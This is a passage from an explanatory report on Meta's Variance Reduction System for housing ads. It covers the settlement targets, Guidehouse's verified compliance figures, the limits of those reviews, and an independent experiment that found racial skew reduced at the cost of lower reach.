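The 50% cutoff also affects the share of ads that meet a variance threshold. Guidehouse tested it on synthetic data, about 10,000 made-up people with surnames and ZIP codes drawn from the census. With a 50% cutoff and no privacy noise, 96.0% of the synthetic ads had a variance of 10% or less. With a 60% cutoff, only 59.5% did. The size of the drop may be specific to the synthetic data. Guidehouse accepted Meta's choice because financial firms commonly use cutoffs between 50% and 60%.

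Meta then adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out an individual's race by comparing totals. The noise can be large for a single ad. When Meta processed the same synthetic data 30 times, the measured variance of one ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%.

On average, the noise makes Meta's results look worse. If delivery matches the eligible audience exactly, any random change to the counts creates a gap. In Guidehouse's test, noise cut coverage at the 10% threshold from 96.0% to 85.3%. Guidehouse's fifth report (2024) identified two cases in which noise could raise coverage. The first is when more ads sit just above a threshold than just below it, which was not true of the real data. The second is when many ads have few impressions, because Meta replaces negative counts with zero, a practice Guidehouse considered reasonable.

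Sampling adds another error. Meta does not store an ad's full eligible audience, so each day it estimates the eligible ratio from a sample of several thousand users. The samples appeared to be random, but they could still distort coverage. In a test on synthetic data in Guidehouse's second report (2023), Meta's samples put coverage for race at 43.6% at the 5% threshold, when the true figure was 39.2%. That 4.4-point error was slightly larger than the margin by which Meta met the matching target for its larger ads in the same period. In the fifth report's test, which used larger samples, they understated coverage by only 0.6 points.

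In late 2023, a software fault left some samples too small. Meta found the fault while looking into Guidehouse's test results and replaced the software on January 16, 2024. According to Guidehouse's third report (2024), 73.2% of the samples drawn between November 24 and December 31 had the full number of users, and over 99.7% had at least 385. Guidehouse considered 385 enough because a random sample of that size usually estimates a group's share to within 5 percentage points. That is a loose standard when an ad's variance has to be 5% or less, though most samples were far larger. A sample of 6,000, Meta's target, has a margin of about 1.3 points.

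### The targets and the results

Meta and the government set rising targets for coverage. The final ones took effect at the end of 2023 and applied for the rest of the agreement:

| Ads counted | Characteristic | Variance threshold | By April 2023 | By August 2023 | By December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| | Sex | 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
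| | Race/ethnicity | 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| | Race/ethnicity | 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| | Sex | 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
| | Race/ethnicity | 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| | Race/ethnicity | 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% |

The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court that ads with more than 1,000 impressions made up the "vast majority" of housing ads. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions had no target. The targets also did not limit how skewed an ad could be once it exceeded the variance threshold. Even at the end, up to 19% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions could have a variance above 10% for race. Each ad also counted equally, whether it had 1,001 impressions or a million.

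Guidehouse verified these figures:

| Ads counted | Characteristic | Variance threshold | Jan.–Apr. 2023 | May–Aug. 2023 | Sept.–Dec. 2023 | Jan.–Apr. 2024 | May–Aug. 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 10% | 89.7% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| | Sex | 5% | 81.6% | 89.1% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| | Race/ethnicity | 10% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
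| | Race/ethnicity | 5% | 56.7% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 68.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 10% | 87.6% | 93.5% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| | Sex | 5% | 78.1% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| | Race/ethnicity | 10% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| | Race/ethnicity | 5% | 52.1% | 57.6% | 58.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |

Meta came closest to missing a target in late 2023, when its coverage for race at the 10% threshold was 1.2 percentage points above the requirement for ads with at least 300 impressions. The targets were consistently harder to meet for race than for sex. In the last period, nearly a third of the larger ads still had a variance above 5% for race.

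It is hard to say how much of this the VRS achieved, because neither side published coverage figures from before the launch. In *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the U.S. Department of Justice said it had concluded that the system would "substantially reduce" variances, but gave no starting figure.

A rough estimate from Meta's live test suggests that the VRS made a real difference, but that most housing ads would have passed the 10% test without it. If the VRS reduced the share of ads above 10% by as much in late 2023 as it had in the live test, then without it about 74% to 87% of ads with at least 300 impressions would have passed for sex, and about 59% to 73% for race. The ranges reflect the two versions of the system.

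### What Guidehouse could check

For every housing ad in Meta's compliance data, Guidehouse received the number of potential and actual impressions for each group. It recalculated variance and coverage from those counts, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly in all five reports. The match rules out an arithmetic error or a misreported result, but it is only weak evidence that the counts were right, since both calculations began with them.

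Guidehouse could not trace the counts back to individual users or impressions because Meta did not provide records at that level. It tested the earlier steps with synthetic data. For example, Meta and Guidehouse each ran BISG on the same made-up people and compared the results. Such tests can show that Meta's software works as described on test data, but not that Meta fed the right real data into it or that BISG correctly estimates the race of real Facebook users.

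Guidehouse also depended on Meta for the list of ads. In its fourth report (2024), Guidehouse disclosed that Meta's calculation had left out some housing ads that advertisers had also labeled as job or credit ads. When Guidehouse added them back, Meta still met its targets. In 2023, the two sides had agreed to count only ads that began and ended within the same four-month period, so a campaign that ran from March to June, across two periods, was not counted in either.

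These limits arose partly because the settlement required the reviewer only to verify the agreed numbers, not to judge whether they were a good measure of fair access to housing ads.

### No public results after August 2024

The Justice Department says Guidehouse updated its fifth report on December 19, 2024, but doesn't say why. The May–August 2024 figures above come from a version dated October 30, so the update may have changed them.

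On the previous year's schedule, a sixth report would have been due around March 1, 2025. Neither that report nor any later one appears to be public, although Meta's duty to report ran until June 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's page for the reviews, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*, was last revised on January 24, 2025, four days after the change of administration. Meta had also promised in December 2023 to post the reports "on an ongoing basis" on its own page, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), but that page has not been updated since.

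The published results cover only about 20 of the 41 months in which the targets applied. The missing reports are not evidence that Meta fell short or that Guidehouse stopped its reviews.

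## Did the new system give people fairer access to housing ads?

With the VRS on, the racial mix of the people who see an ad moves closer to the mix of people eligible to see it, but the ad usually reaches fewer people for the same money. These are the main findings of *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which appears to be the only independent experiment on the system. The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Southern California, bought ads as ordinary customers, without help or data from Meta, and none of the ads was for housing.

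### The same ad, with and without the VRS

Meta turns the VRS on when an advertiser labels an ad as housing, so the researchers ran each ad twice, once with the label and once without, and kept the content, budget and audience makeup the same. Meta requires real housing ads to carry the label and may reject them without it, so the researchers used other kinds of ads, which Meta seems to let advertisers label as housing.

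They used six ads: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for a financial product. They expected Meta to show the hair ad mostly to Black women and the golf ad mostly to white men. They chose the university ads because *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) had found racial skew in how Meta delivered college ads, a type of ad the VRS did not cover.

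Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average. Each audience was a list of 30,000 people from North Carolina voter records, split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The researchers inferred viewers' race from their location, using the same method as Ali and colleagues. They tested each of the six ads on three audiences for race and three for sex, which made 36 pairs.

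The housing label greatly reduced racial variance in ad delivery. All 18 ads had a racial variance above 10% without the label, but with it all 18 were below 10%, and 15 were below 5%. In one set of tests, Black users accounted for 60–65% of the hair ad's delivery without the label and about 43–44% with it. Variance by sex had less room to improve, since it was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 unlabeled ads.

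These figures depend on a baseline that the researchers had to estimate, because Meta does not publish an ad's eligible ratio. They used the average delivery of their own VRS ads, which was 42% Black and 58% white. This is partly circular, because if the VRS missed its target by the same amount every time, the average would hide the error. But the researchers also checked how many people on their lists Meta had matched to real accounts, and the matched audience was about 43% Black and 57% white. This makes a large hidden error unlikely, although the researchers counted each person equally, while Meta's baseline gives more weight to people who see more ads.

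The results show that the VRS can correct a strong racial skew, but not how much it helps a typical housing ad, because Imana and colleagues picked several ads that they expected to be skewed. Some of the skew may also have come from geography. To save money, they did not rerun the ads with the Black and white regions swapped, a step they said had made little difference in earlier work.

Besides turning on the VRS, the housing label may switch an ad to delivery models without data on protected characteristics, a change Meta had announced for housing ads. If so, the comparison measured the combined effect of both changes.

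### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, the VRS reduced average reach, the number of different people who saw an ad, by 9.82%. The cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02% on average. Most of that increase follows from the lower reach, because both ads in a pair had the same budget and reaching 9.82% fewer people would raise the cost per person by about 11%.

A likely reason is that the VRS bids more for users who would otherwise not see the ad, and those users may be expensive to reach. A landlord would have to spend more to reach as many people as before. Meta does not tell advertisers how the VRS has changed their bids, so a landlord can't tell how much of the bill comes from it. Imana and colleagues suggested that Meta could bear part of the cost by changing how it prices these ads.

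The size of the cost is less certain than its direction. The researchers showed the two ads in each pair to different audiences so that the ads would not bid against each other, but the two may therefore have faced different competition from other advertisers. The researchers repeated every test on three audiences, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole result. But all the ads were small and ran for one day in one state, and the VRS took a few hours to start working. The cost could be higher or lower for an apartment complex that advertises for months.

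### Making delivery equal by showing an ad to fewer people

Suppose an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, and the eligible audience is half women. Meta could even out the numbers by showing the ad to 200 more women or to 200 fewer men. The second method, called leveling down, helps no one, but it would still meet the settlement's targets because they did not limit how far an ad's total impressions could fall.

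The researchers looked for this in six pairs of the hair ad. When the VRS was on, the ad reached fewer Black users and fewer white users in one pair, and fewer men and fewer women in three others. In a fifth pair, it lost many viewers from one racial group without gaining a similar number from the other.

This is weaker evidence about housing than the overall drop in reach. It comes from a single product whose ads Meta tends to show to Black women, so the VRS was supposed to shift impressions toward white users and men. The test can't show whether Black users would gain when Meta delivers an ad disproportionately to white users, which was the government's main concern about homes in mostly white areas. It does show that the VRS can reduce Black users' access as well as increase it. If Meta showed a housing ad mostly to Black users, as it did with some of Ali and colleagues' ads, but only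 half of the eligible audience were Black, the VRS would shift impressions to white users.

The researchers also had to correct this part of the study, because the version they presented in June 2025 miscalculated the hair ad's reach and cost for men. They fixed the numbers and said their conclusions had not changed. The correction matters because three of the four pairs in which both groups shrank compared men and women. Even the corrected version lists one of those three as an exception to the general rise in cost. That is odd, because cost should rise when fewer men and fewer women see an ad on the same budget. The ad may have left some of its budget unspent, or the rise may have been very small.

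### Counting impressions instead of people

The settlement measured variance in impressions, so an ad can meet the target without reaching similar numbers of people in each group. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. Men and women each account for 100 impressions, so if the eligible ratio is 50:50, the variance is zero even though the ad reached 100 men and only one woman.

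The example is extreme, and the researchers did not report finding anything like it. Repetition also has some value, since people often miss an ad the first time, but seeing the same listing again doesn't tell them about other apartments. The researchers recommended measuring variance by reach instead. Meta could probably do this without collecting new kinds of data, since it already reports reach to advertisers.

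### Could Meta leave out the biggest ads?

Because the targets counted every ad equally, Meta could have met them while leaving its largest campaigns skewed. If the 19% of ads allowed to exceed the 10% threshold for race were the largest ones, they could account for most of the housing ad views.

To estimate what share of impressions could be exempt, the researchers used a sample of about 32,900 political ads that ran on Meta's platforms in 2024, because Meta publishes data on the size of political ads. The ads had 1.3 billion impressions, most of them from a small number of very large campaigns. Leaving out the largest 19% of the ads would exempt 78.9% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if the ads were chosen at random. Up to 39% of ads could miss the 5% threshold for race, and if those were the largest ads, 90.3% of impressions would be exempt.

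The settlement's terms allowed this, but nobody has shown that Meta did it. Housing ads may also vary less in size than political ones.

There is also some reason to doubt it, because the VRS has more chances to correct the delivery of a large ad than a small one. In Guidehouse's figures, coverage was consistently a little higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300. But those figures don't show the very largest campaigns separately, so those campaigns could still have had worse results. Guidehouse had impression counts for each ad and could have compared large campaigns with small ones. Imana and colleagues recommended that the reviewer make this comparison and that future settlements set separate targets for ads of different sizes.

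### Job and credit ads

In October 2023, Meta said it had extended the VRS to job and credit ads in the United States, according to Austin. It also planned to start using the system for housing and job ads in Canada by the end of that month. The settlement required neither step, and Meta has published no coverage targets for job or credit ads.

Imana and colleagues tested the extension in the US by labeling the hair ad as a job ad and as a credit ad, and running each version on three audiences. Black users accounted for 55–60% of delivery, a variance of 13 to 18 percentage points from the 42% baseline. The variance was 18 to 23 points without a label and only 1 or 2 with the housing label.

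The researchers concluded that Meta applied looser standards where there was no court oversight. The results are consistent with this, but the test used only one product and three audiences, and the ad had nothing to do with jobs or credit. The results could also mean that the VRS worked more slowly for these ads or was not running. They are still a good reason not to assume that the Guidehouse reports on housing ads apply to job and credit ads.

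### Splitting the budget

The researchers then tried a simpler way to balance an audience. They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of one $20 ad under the VRS. In the vast majority of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group and cost less per person.

This is good evidence that the VRS loses more reach than it has to, but weaker evidence that budget-splitting is fairer. An equal split aims for equal spending on each group, while the VRS aims to match the makeup of the eligible audience, which was about 58% white in these tests. The researchers reported reach and cost for the split campaigns but not variance, and they acknowledged that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions.

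Corpus and Koenecke (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) encountered this problem with a state agency's real ads on Google Search. The agency wanted its advice for small businesses to reach women and men equally. In a campaign designed to maximize clicks, men received 55.0% of the impressions shown to people whose sex Google had inferred. Separate, equally funded campaigns for men and women lowered men's share to 52.2%. The remaining gap may be because women cost more to reach.

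When the researchers included people whose sex Google could not infer, the figure barely changed, to 54.7%. Both versions also cost more per impression than the agency's ordinary campaign. Budget-splitting may therefore cost less than the VRS but more than making no adjustment.

A landlord could not legally copy the method, because Meta's rules and the settlement barred advertisers from targeting housing ads by race or sex, so Meta would have to split the budget itself. Imana and colleagues suggested that it could use the same estimates of race that it uses for the VRS. But the VRS adjusts bids without receiving a viewer's race, whereas to split a budget by race, Meta would have to assign each user to a racial group before showing the ad. That would give up some of the privacy the VRS was designed to protect and make a claim of disparate treatment easier to bring. Splitting by sex would raise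 fewer privacy problems, since most users give their sex in their profiles, but the VRS had less disparity to correct by sex than by race.

### Other critics, and the replies

Critics objected to the VRS before anyone tested it. Albert, a former staff member of AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that studies automated decisions, collected several of their objections in *Don’t count on Meta’s new AI system to solve discriminatory ads* and called the system "more band-aid than AI fairness solution." Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Albert that Guidehouse's first report did not reveal how many housing ads had very large audiences or how many users Meta could not classify by race or sex. "They should at least document how big their blind spot is," Gillmor said. The missing figures on audience size would help settle whether Meta neglected its biggest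 campaigns.

Muhammad Ali, who had led the 2019 study of Meta's ad delivery, told Albert that the engineering was "very commendable" but that Meta had built a complex system to fix one narrow problem. He also doubted that Meta could soon use the VRS outside the United States, because it estimates race from American census data. Meta had just announced that it would extend the system to Canada, but it announced no extension to Europe. In Germany, AlgorithmWatch had tested a job ad for truck drivers, and Facebook showed it to 4,864 men and 386 women.

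In June 2025, Upturn, an American group that works on technology and civil rights, published minimum standards for fair ad delivery and concluded that the VRS fell short of them. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) based that assessment on the experiment by Imana and colleagues and had feedback from two of the experiment's researchers, so it does not independently confirm their results. Separately, one of Upturn's standards is that a fairness goal should not depend on how a platform delivered ads in the past, but Meta's baseline does. If Meta has been showing one group fewer ads of all kinds, the VRS will aim to show that group fewer housing ads too.

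Ebadolahi also argued that platforms should ask users which housing, job and credit ads they want to see. Imana and colleagues similarly proposed a setting that would let people turn off Meta's relevance predictions for these ads but keep them for others. Someone looking for a home would then not have to depend on Meta's guess about whether they would click.

Meta responded to Albert's questions only by referring him to its existing public statements. Guidehouse declined to comment, citing client confidentiality. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have replied publicly to the 2025 experiment. In January 2023, the Justice Department said it would make sure the VRS "addresses and eliminates discriminatory delivery," but the targets it announced that day allowed many ads to remain skewed. No outside audit of the VRS appears to have come out since mid-2025.

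### From ads to homes

No published study appears to have measured whether the VRS changed who clicked on housing ads, contacted landlords or moved. Meta has data on clicks but would not usually know who signed a lease. Landlords know who signed, but may not be able to tell which tenants first saw an ad on Facebook.

Outside researchers could run a more modest test by repeating the government's test of ads for homes in a mostly Black town and a mostly white one, this time labeling every ad as housing. They would be comparing the two towns, so they would not need a version without the VRS. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so it is not known whether the steering the government described has stopped.
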